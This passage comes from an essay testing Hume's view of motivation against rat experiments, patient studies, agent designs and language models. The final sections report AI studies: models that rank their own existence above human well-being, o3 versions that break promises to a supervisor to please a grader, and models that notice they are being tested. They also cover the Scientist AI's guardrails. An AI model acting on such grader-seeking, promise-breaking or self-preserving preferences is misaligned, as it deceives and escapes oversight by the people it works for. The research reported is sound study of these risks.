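where r(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose a rat usually reached the end of the maze two steps after turning left at some junction, and six steps after turning right because it wandered into a blind alley first. With a discount factor of 0.9, M is 0.9² = 0.81 for the left turn and 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for the right. While the end box is empty, r is 0 and both turns are worth nothing. If the rat finds food worth 10 there, the turns are immediately worth 8.1 and 5.3, and the rat has a reason to go left without learning anything more about the route.

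M depends on how the rat moved while exploring, so this model predicts that the way a rat explores affects its later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the model to an older experiment by Karn and Munn, who compared five groups of rats and found that the type of exposure before the reward strongly affected later learning. In one group, each exploratory trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later appear. Other groups only got used to being confined. The rats may therefore learn partly a record of their own usual movements rather than a neutral map.

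Tolman's talk of "cognitive maps" has had a mixed reception. In another of his experiments, the sunburst maze, rats seemed to take a shortcut toward food when he blocked the route they knew. In their meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), Duvelle and Grieves found that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025) that later readers have distorted Tolman's views by treating him as an early believer in inner representations. Neither criticism undermines latent learning, which requires only that the rats learned something useful before they had any reason to use it.

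The maze experiment doesn't show that facts alone produce no action, as Hume claimed, because the unrewarded rats kept moving and had some motive to do so. They were hungry, and *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. The experiment does show that knowing the route had little effect on the rats' errors until there was a larger reward at the end.

The other limitation is that Tolman and Honzik changed the behaviour of rats that were already hungry by giving them a new fact, that there was food in the end box. Hume allows for this, since he says that reason can reveal the existence of something that excites a passion, but an anti-Humean could say that the discovery itself moved the rats. To separate the two views, an experimenter would need to keep the facts about the maze the same and change how much the rats value the food.

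### Changing what food is worth

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the first kind and others ill after eating the second. When the lever was available again, those made ill after eating the first kind pressed it less than the others.

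In the final test, pressing the lever produced no pellets, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine what they learned in training, that pressing produces a certain pellet, with what they learned separately, that this pellet is no longer worth having. This procedure, known as outcome devaluation, changes evaluative information while the facts about the lever stay the same. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes another way to devalue a food, which is to let the animal eat its fill of it.

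Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but pressed about as much as before if they had earned 500. Psychologists call the behaviour of the first group goal-directed and that of the second habitual. The usual explanation for the habit is that the sight of the lever comes to trigger the press without any thought of the pellet.

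*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* offers an explanation of why practice should have this effect. In its model, thinking ahead gives more accurate values but takes time, so the agent does it only when the extra accuracy outweighs the delay. In the simulated experiment, pressing a lever and then going to the food tray earns a reward of 1, and devaluation changes the reward to −1. After moderate training, the agent still thinks ahead and uses the new reward. After long training, its stored values have become reliable enough that it stops thinking ahead, so it acts on an outdated value.

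If habits work like this, a habitual press still depends on an evaluation, though an old one, whereas if they are simple triggers, it depends on none. The experiments don't settle which account is right, because both predict that the rat will keep pressing. Either way, an animal can act without any current evaluation in favour of what it is doing.

A rat can know that a lever produces a pellet, have an aversion to the pellet and press the lever anyway out of habit. This counts against the idea that every action comes from a belief about how to get something the agent now wants. But it is not a counterexample to Hume's claim that facts alone do not produce action. Later in the *Treatise*, he says that custom first makes an action easier and then produces an inclination to do it, so he would probably have treated a habit as closer to a passion than to a belief.

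Researchers have found it hard to show the same change in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which longer training failed to make people more habitual. Two of them used the task from a 2009 study that had seemed to show this effect. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) later reported a method that produces habits through practice.

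Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Suppose pressing a key takes an effort of 2 and earns a snack worth 10. If eating a bowl of the same snack beforehand lowers its worth only to 6, pressing is still worthwhile, and a person who weighs everything correctly will carry on. An experimenter who assumed that the snack was now worth nothing would wrongly conclude that the person was acting from habit. In any experiment meant to change an animal's evaluations, researchers therefore need to check that the evaluations have changed.

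### A cue for salt

In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the rats learned from experience that the pellets made them ill. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed what something was worth to rats without first letting them experience its new value.

The experiment used 12 rats. When one metal lever came out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube delivered a 9 per cent sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar solution and a third with nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to get the solutions. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

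Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. Several days later, after their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost most of their attraction to the salt lever.

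The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, and nothing they experienced before the test told them that salt would now taste good. A learner that relied only on stored values, like the temporal-difference learner described earlier, would have gone on avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the body's state enters the calculation directly:

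Ṽ = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned in the past, κ represents the current state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. Normally κ is 1, and since log 1 = 0, the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and nothing of value comes next. If κ rises to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, so Ṽ becomes about 1 and the cue is attractive. Multiplying r by κ would not work, because it would make a negative value more negative. The equation doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed. κ has to be specific to salt, so the brain must also use the fact that only this lever predicts salt.

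This experiment is better evidence for Hume's view than latent learning, because the rats' behaviour reversed at once when their bodily need changed, while the facts about the lever stayed the same. A lack of sodium is also a fact, and the rats' brains detected it, but they did so with need sensors, like those that respond to low blood sugar. The experiment can't show that a belief could never have the same effect in some other creature, or that a rat with no needs would do nothing.

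Robinson and Berridge's result also doesn't show that every kind of action responds to a new need so quickly. They contrast it with earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats didn't perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. An animal's attraction to a cue may change at once, while the value it uses to plan its actions changes only after it has experienced the reward in its new state. If so, a rat has more than one store of evaluative information, and the stores can conflict.

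### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a cue or reward on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape and shake their heads after something bitter.

The salt experiment is not a pure case of wanting without liking, because the rats, which had never liked the salt, were ready to like it by the time they wanted it. Near the end of each presentation, the salt lever produced liking reactions in over 80 per cent of the deprived rats, although no salt arrived. When the rats tasted the salt again, they made about 40 times as many liking reactions as before. Bodily needs often change pleasure in this way. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review by Berridge, gives the ordinary examples of food being more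 pleasant to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one.

Other experiments more clearly separate liking food from being motivated to eat it. In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still showed the normal signs of liking sugar when it entered their mouths. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the reverse when they electrically stimulated the hypothalamus. The rats ate eagerly, but reacted to the taste of food no more favourably than before, and if anything with more disgust.

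If facial reactions measure pleasure, a rat can evaluate food without being moved to eat it, and can eat more without evaluating the food more highly. This supports distinguishing evaluative information from control information. It is also a problem for the part of Hume's account that traces desire to the prospect of pleasure, and for Sinhababu's theory that desire makes the thought of its object pleasant. However, neither view is about taste reactions, and rats cannot report whether they enjoy the thought of eating.

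### Patients who start almost nothing

A brain injury that leaves someone well informed but inactive might seem the best natural test of Hume's claim, because people can report what they know. In the 1980s, French neurologists described patients with such injuries. One young woman was badly sunburned at the beach because she didn't move when the shade of her umbrella moved. Another patient, a professor, would sit silently in front of his doctor until asked a question, then answer sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had been thinking about nothing.

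Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These structures, deep in the brain, help select and start actions. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight such patients, who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. They had few or no problems with movement, so paralysis doesn't explain their inactivity. Some performed repetitive, compulsive activities, so the condition doesn't abolish all unprompted action.

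Patients with auto-activation deficit typically act well when someone tells them to. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) used this contrast to find out what had gone wrong, comparing 13 patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a grip. In another, participants could win different amounts of money, and a harder squeeze won more. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating when something excites a person.

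Patients with auto-activation deficit and patients with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip equally well to instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for large sums than for small ones. The patients with auto-activation deficit seem to have known how much was at stake and reacted to it, but this did not affect their effort. If so, they had both factual and evaluative information but lacked a link from evaluation to control.

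The evaluative part calls for caution. Skin conductance measures excitement, which isn't the same as ranking one outcome above another. The comparison group also had a disease that often causes apathy, so a normal result means only that the patients were no worse than other patients.

The effect of instructions is hard to interpret. When a doctor says "squeeze hard", the patient gets a goal without having to produce one, so the instruction could supply the missing control information. A Humean can add that the patient must still want to cooperate. An anti-Humean can reply that the patient only believes that the doctor has asked for something, and that this belief is enough to produce the action. The patients' behaviour fits both accounts, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that these patients have no desires at all.

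### A patient whose motivation returned

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man, before and after treatment. He had suffered strokes on both sides of his brain in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed, but he had lost his job and couldn't bring himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet he never set up his music system after moving to a new flat.

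One experiment used a simulated traffic light. KD had to look at a target when the light turned green, and the sooner he did so, the more he earned. If his eyes moved t milliseconds after green, the reward in pence was

R = 150 e^(−t/100)

Moving before the light turns green incurs a fine of 10 pence. A person who waits for green takes around 280 milliseconds to react and earns 9 pence. Someone who guesses when the light will change and moves 63 milliseconds after it does earns 80 pence, but risks the fine. Healthy people made many such guesses, but KD made very few. In a second experiment, only targets on one side earned money, and healthy people looked slightly faster toward that side.

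| | Early eye movements at the traffic light | Time to look at paid side | Time to look at unpaid side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 42% | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD, on ropinirole | 45% | 183 ms | 208 ms |

Levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, made KD respond to reward within an hour of a single dose. The effect largely disappeared when he later stopped taking it. Ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, had a stronger effect on his daily life. He talked more readily, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job.

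The treatment changed what KD did, although nobody had told him anything new about the value of work. This is roughly what a Humean would expect if the treatment restored his desires. Practice doesn't explain the difference between the two sides, because that difference vanished without the drug. KD might at first have been avoiding the risk of a fine at the traffic light, but the second experiment had no fines.

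It is less clear which kind of information the drug restored. Unlike the patients who squeezed the grip, KD was not tested separately for how he reacted to money, so either his evaluations or their effect on his actions might have been weak. He is also only one patient, and recent reports have done little to clarify the matter. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (2026), for instance, describes a patient who became mute and motionless after strokes in the same region, but the patient also had epileptic seizures, which makes it harder to tell what caused the inactivity.

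### The Iowa gambling task

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the brain behind the forehead, do act, but they often make bad decisions about money and relationships even when they seem to understand the situation. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that they lack "somatic markers", bodily feelings that mark an option as good or bad based on past experience.

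His group designed a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to study such decisions. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) summarise its rules and the group's main results in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards from four decks. Every card in decks A and B wins $100, but some also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250 overall. Cards in decks C and D win only $50, but the penalties total $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250.

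In their 1997 study, healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat slightly before choosing a bad one, before they could say which decks were good. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't show this sweating and kept choosing the bad decks, several of them even after they had worked out which decks were bad. This last finding matters most for Hume's claim, because these patients seemed to have the facts and even the right judgment about them.

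Most of the later argument has been about the healthy players. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that these players knew more than the original questions had revealed. Those questions asked only what players knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland gave these questions to 20 students and a much more detailed questionnaire to another 20. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, the second group rated each deck and estimated its winnings, how often it carried penalties and how large they were.

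Maia and McClelland used these answers to calculate what each player should expect from each deck. For example, a player who thought that deck B paid $100 a card and charged $1,250 once in every ten cards should expect to lose 1,250/10 − 100 = $25 a card. Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it was from one of the two decks that had paid best so far in that player's own experience. Nearly everyone who chose well could also report knowledge that would justify the choice. The players' answers favoured the good decks more reliably than their choices did.

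So the game gives no reason to think that feelings guide healthy people before they know anything useful. Maia and McClelland say they haven't shown that the players used this knowledge when they chose. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) similarly concluded that improvement follows knowledge, not differences in bodily signals. But *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) found that players responded more to how often a deck won or lost than to its long-run total.

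Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis never depended on the players' ignorance. They held that emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of those signals. They took the gap between the students' answers and their choices as further evidence that knowledge isn't enough for good decisions. Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation. Players who aren't yet sure about the decks may sensibly choose one that seems worse in order to learn more about it.

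### Why the patients chose badly

Maia and McClelland proposed another explanation of the patients' choices, though they didn't test any patients. The bad decks look excellent at first. In one of them, nine cards in a row each win $100 before the first penalty, which is $1,250. A player therefore has to learn to like a deck and then reverse that preference, and patients with ventromedial damage are often bad at reversals.

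Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. In this version, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. This result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to act on knowledge of what is good or bad. Bechara and colleagues answer that reversing a preference requires an emotional signal to stop, but this makes their hypothesis much narrower than it first appeared. They also agree that damage to another region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, can impair play for other reasons, such as poor working memory.

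The reversal explanation still doesn't account for why people can know what to do and not do it. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and his colleagues, people with damage in the lower frontal lobes saw one of two patterns at a time on a screen. They won a point for touching one pattern and lost a point for touching the other. After they had learned this, the experimenters swapped which pattern won. Patients could say that the rule had changed, yet kept touching the pattern that now lost them points.

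A Humean can say that these patients were still attracted to the old pattern despite their new belief. That seems reasonable, and the case resembles that of the rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. But the patients presumably still wanted to win points, so their belief and desire together gave them a reason to stop, and they didn't. The experiment therefore shows that having the right belief and the right desire isn't always enough to produce the right action, which is a different point from Hume's.

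Using patients with brain damage to test Hume's claim raises a more general problem. Maia and McClelland point out that an injury could stop knowledge from affecting behaviour by breaking the connection between them at any point. An anti-Humean would expect the same failure, because the injury would have cut the path through which a belief normally moves a person to act. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know whether the damaged tissue carried a desire or only passed on the effect of a belief, which neither card games nor grip tests can show.

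## How the classification applies to artificial agents

An engineer can delete one part of a program and run the rest, which nobody can do with a patient. This makes factual, control and evaluative information fairly easy to find in programs with hand-written goals, but it is harder to find in systems that acquired their behaviour through training.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a program

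In the mid-1980s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began designing programs around beliefs, desires and intentions, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan. Wooldridge explains the design in *Intelligent Agents* and notes that engineers used one version to diagnose faults in the space shuttle.

Such a program keeps a set of beliefs B, a set of options D, which Wooldridge calls the agent's desires, and a set of intentions I. When new sensor input arrives, it goes through four steps:

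B ← revise(B, input)

D ← options(B, I)

I ← filter(B, D, I)

action ← execute(I)

Suppose a hospital robot intends to take medicine to the fifth floor by lift, and its camera detects an "out of order" sign. The first step replaces the belief that the lift works with the belief that it is broken. The second produces other ways to deliver the medicine, such as driving up the ramps or handing it to a porter. The third replaces the intention to take the lift with one of these options, such as driving up the ramps. The fourth selects an action the robot can take immediately, such as driving to the foot of the first ramp. The loop then starts again because, as *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* points out, an agent controls only the commands it sends to its motors, so the robot can't be sure that the drive will succeed.

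The beliefs are factual information and the intentions are control information. The "desires" are also control information, because they list the robot's possible actions without ranking them. The evaluative information is in the filter, which drops an intention if its expected losses exceed its expected gains.

Removing each part has a different effect. If the robot's beliefs never change, it keeps waiting at the broken lift. If the filter loses its figures for drawbacks and benefits, the robot can still adopt any possible option, so the medicine arrives, but the robot may spend an hour on the ramps when a porter could have delivered it in five minutes. Without intentions or options, the robot keeps its beliefs about the lift up to date but never moves.

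The motionless robot fits Hume's claim. But the options step uses beliefs as well as intentions, so a programmer could add a rule that turns the belief that the floor is wet into the option of mopping it, much like the earlier rule that turned beliefs about the good into motives. The design therefore supports the claim that facts need control information to produce action, but it doesn't show that they also need an earlier desire.

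A program also needs to control how often it reconsiders its intentions. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered constantly. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering, but cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly.

Some robots work without storing any beliefs or intentions. Wooldridge describes Luc Steels's design for robots that collect rock samples on a distant planet. A robot carrying a sample drops two crumbs at a time on its way back to base. An empty-handed robot that finds crumbs picks one up and follows the trail outward. Once the rock runs out, robots stop adding crumbs to the trail, and outgoing robots gradually remove those that remain. The trail on the ground holds the information about where the rock is, and the control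 information is a list of triggers in a fixed order. Avoiding obstacles comes first, so the order implicitly ranks avoiding a crash above collecting a rock. Without crumbs, the robots could still find samples by wandering at random, but more slowly.

### Learning with and without a world model

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that belief-desire-intention frameworks don't easily accommodate statistical learning. The paper instead uses causal diagrams with chance, decision and utility variables, which correspond roughly to factual, control and evaluative information.

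One of their examples is a system that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system has inferred which. It can recommend a comedy, a drama or something addictive, and the user watches anything that is addictive or suits their taste. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Matching the user's taste and always recommending addictive videos both score 1 every time, so the system has no reason to choose the first policy, which is more helpful. Only the helpful policy uses the fact about the user's taste. Without that fact, a system that recommended only comedy and drama would average 0.5, while the addictive policy would still score 1.

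Reinforcement learners differ in whether they store facts and rewards separately. Suppose the hospital robot starts each trip at a junction. Turning left takes it to the pharmacy in two steps for a reward of 10, and turning right takes it to the laundry in one step for a reward of 4. The discount factor is 0.9. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action in each situation. After many trips, its values at the junction are 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 for left and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for right. A model-based learner stores where each turn leads and, separately, the reward at each place. When it needs the action values, it calculates the same numbers from this information with the Bellman equation.

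Like the robot that stored only products of probabilities and utilities, the model-free learner combines facts and evaluation in a single number. An even chance of a reward of 20 after two steps would also give a value of 8.1.

Suppose the hospital runs short of clean sheets and changes the rewards to 2 for the pharmacy and 10 for the laundry. The model-based robot recalculates and turns right on its next trip. The model-free robot has no separate record of the rewards to update, so it has to learn the change from experience. A trip to the pharmacy is now worth 1.62. If each trip moves the stored value halfway toward the trip's worth, the value of turning left falls from 8.1 to 4.86 and then to 3.24. The robot therefore makes two more trips to the pharmacy before it tries the laundry, much as Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted.

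If an engineer deletes all the rewards, the model-based robot values both turns at zero and has no basis for choosing. The model-free robot keeps turning left until experience lowers its stored values. Other learners store only a policy, which was shaped by evaluation but can be carried out without it. An agent with no explicit world model can still have facts. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough long-term goals must encode facts about its environment in its choices.

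### Storing predictions apart from rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which later researchers applied to latent learning in rats, is a compromise between these designs. It keeps predicted visits apart from rewards but doesn't store the individual steps. For the hospital robot, the table of predicted visits might be:

| Turn at the junction | Pharmacy | Laundry | Store cupboard |
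|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the original rewards, left is worth 8.1 and right 3.6. With the new ones, left is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and right 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot turns right on its next trip, although the table has not changed.

The robot adapts less well to a new fact. Suppose the rewards are back to 10 and 4, and someone carries the robot to the corridor outside the pharmacy, where it finds the door locked. The robot corrects its predictions for the corridor, but its prediction for turning left at the junction is stored separately and is still 0.81. The next time the robot starts from the junction, it turns left and reaches the locked door again. A model-based robot would turn right, because it would combine the fact that left leads to the corridor with the fact that the corridor no longer leads to the pharmacy.

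The table also reflects the robot's old goals. The store cupboard opens off the left-hand corridor, but the robot has always gone past it to the pharmacy, so the cupboard's entry is 0. If the hospital puts a reward of 50 on visiting the cupboard, this adds 0 × 50 = 0 to the value of turning left. The entry correctly describes where the robot used to go, but that depended on what used to earn rewards, so the successor representation doesn't fully separate facts from values.

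### Language models as predictors

A language model starts out as a text predictor that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probabilities carry factual information about text and, indirectly, about the world it describes. The program's loop is control information, and without it the model would produce only a list of probabilities. If the program always picked the least likely token, the same model would produce gibberish.

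In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model with only this training is not goal-directed, meaning that it does not prefer one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities is not, but they say that one that artificially gives double weight to one class does have a preference. They add that people can still use an untuned language model to pursue goals, because if the input describes someone's goals, the model continues with what a person with those goals would probably write.

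An instruction in the prompt can therefore be either factual or control information. To an untuned model, "Translate this letter into French" is evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. The next text might be a French letter or the second question of a language exam. After being trained to follow instructions, the model reliably translates the letter. If the user deletes the sentence, the model stops translating, although its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. The sentence is explicit control information, while the tendency to follow it is implicit in the weights.

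Developers also train language models on people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. The scores predict which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. During training, the evaluative information is explicit in the reward model. Afterwards, the developer can switch off the reward model, and the language model will keep answering as it learned to. It may have acquired a ranking of its own, or only habits of response that people tend to like.

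### Whether language models have stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

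They then tried to explain the answers by giving each outcome x a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits the answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

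Larger models gave more decisive and more coherent answers. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. Some rankings were disturbing, such as those that placed the AI's own existence above human well-being. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training.

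This is good evidence that the answers have a common structure. It is weaker evidence that the models have evaluative information of their own. A model that had learned how people typically rank outcomes, or how an AI in a story would, could give equally coherent answers. It would have factual information about rankings, like Pollock's knowledge that he enjoys skiing, which didn't make him want to go. More capable models should also be better at predicting such rankings, so the increase in coherence with size fits both explanations.

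The forced choice also hides some differences between models. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time across the two orders, and the method would treat it as indifferent. A model that would otherwise have declined to choose cannot do so. The retraining result shows that a ranking can be consistent across hundreds of questions and still change with further training.

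### Changing what a model believes

Answers about preferences may also depend on what a model infers about the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models that recognised they were being tested when given a choice between pleasing users and pleasing a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In one example, the model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its answer alone would have suggested that it put users first.

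It is hard to tell whether a model pursues what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because graders normally reward what developers want. Ward and colleagues propose a general test of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have found another action just as good, provided that action guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't have started the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

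A test of this kind requires changing what an action leads to, or what the agent believes it leads to. Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs by training two copies of a model to predict different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with thousands in each set. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other set reverses this. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader rewards according to its documents, the copies' behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader.

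An earlier version of the experiment, which changed the supposed preference of only one party, didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style. The new method removes this ambiguity by giving two parties conflicting preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

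They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one experiment, the documents created a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
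|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measure such differences in log-odds, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. On this scale, the two beliefs differ by about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

Both versions learned from the same documents, so the new beliefs alone can't explain why the late version responded so much more strongly. The natural explanation is that further reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to do what the grader rewards, and the model learned from the documents what that was. A Humean would expect this pattern. The late version might instead have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. In the coding tests, comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little over the run, which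 is also evidence against a general increase in suggestibility.

These results suggest that the late version had no stable preference for honesty, since it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time under one belief and 13 per cent under the other. Its tendency to follow the grader may be more stable, but the experiment doesn't show whether that tendency is a goal or a learned rule closer to a trigger. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The size of the effect also varies between models. Training to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

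### A predictor with no goals of its own

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to avoid producing such tendencies. Its *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people trains them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. LawZero's alternative is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the design on the idea that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without having preferences about what happens in it.

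In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a more formal account of the training. The training data distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. If a character in a novel says "I must not let them switch me off", the data record that someone wrote this sentence, so the predictor has to explain the sentence rather than continue in the same voice. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

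Even this system needs control information to answer a question. Suppose a doctor asks how likely a drug is to damage a patient's liver. The question specifies what to work out. A program has to pass the question to the neural network. It then has to either accept a quick estimate or get a component called the Explainer to propose relevant statements, such as "the patient has taken a similar drug before", and average over them. These steps resemble the eye refocusing when someone looks at an apple, and none of them involves a goal concerning the patient's liver.

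The system also needs evaluative information, since its training ranks possible predictors by how well they fit the data. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues warned that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. They therefore train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so that changing the world can't improve its score.

Deciding whether to release an answer requires another evaluation. In the 2026 design, a guardrail takes the log-odds of a specified harm if the system answers, subtracts the log-odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold α. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.002 with the answer and 0.001 without it. The difference is about 0.69, so the system answers if α is 1 and stays silent if α is 0.5. The predictor supplies both probabilities, but people have to choose α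 and decide what counts as harm.

Some questions don't have a single accurate answer. Suppose a bank will probably survive if the system publishes a 5 per cent chance of failure, but a forecast of 95 per cent would start a panic and probably ruin it. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give. The 2025 proposal and the 2026 paper both use something besides the facts to determine the answer. In the 2025 proposal, the system predicts what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. This gives a definite answer, but it may be wrong once people read it. In the 2026 paper, the surrounding program chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit criteria that people can inspect.

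### Whether the predictor would stay harmless

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training could multiply that fraction. They prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

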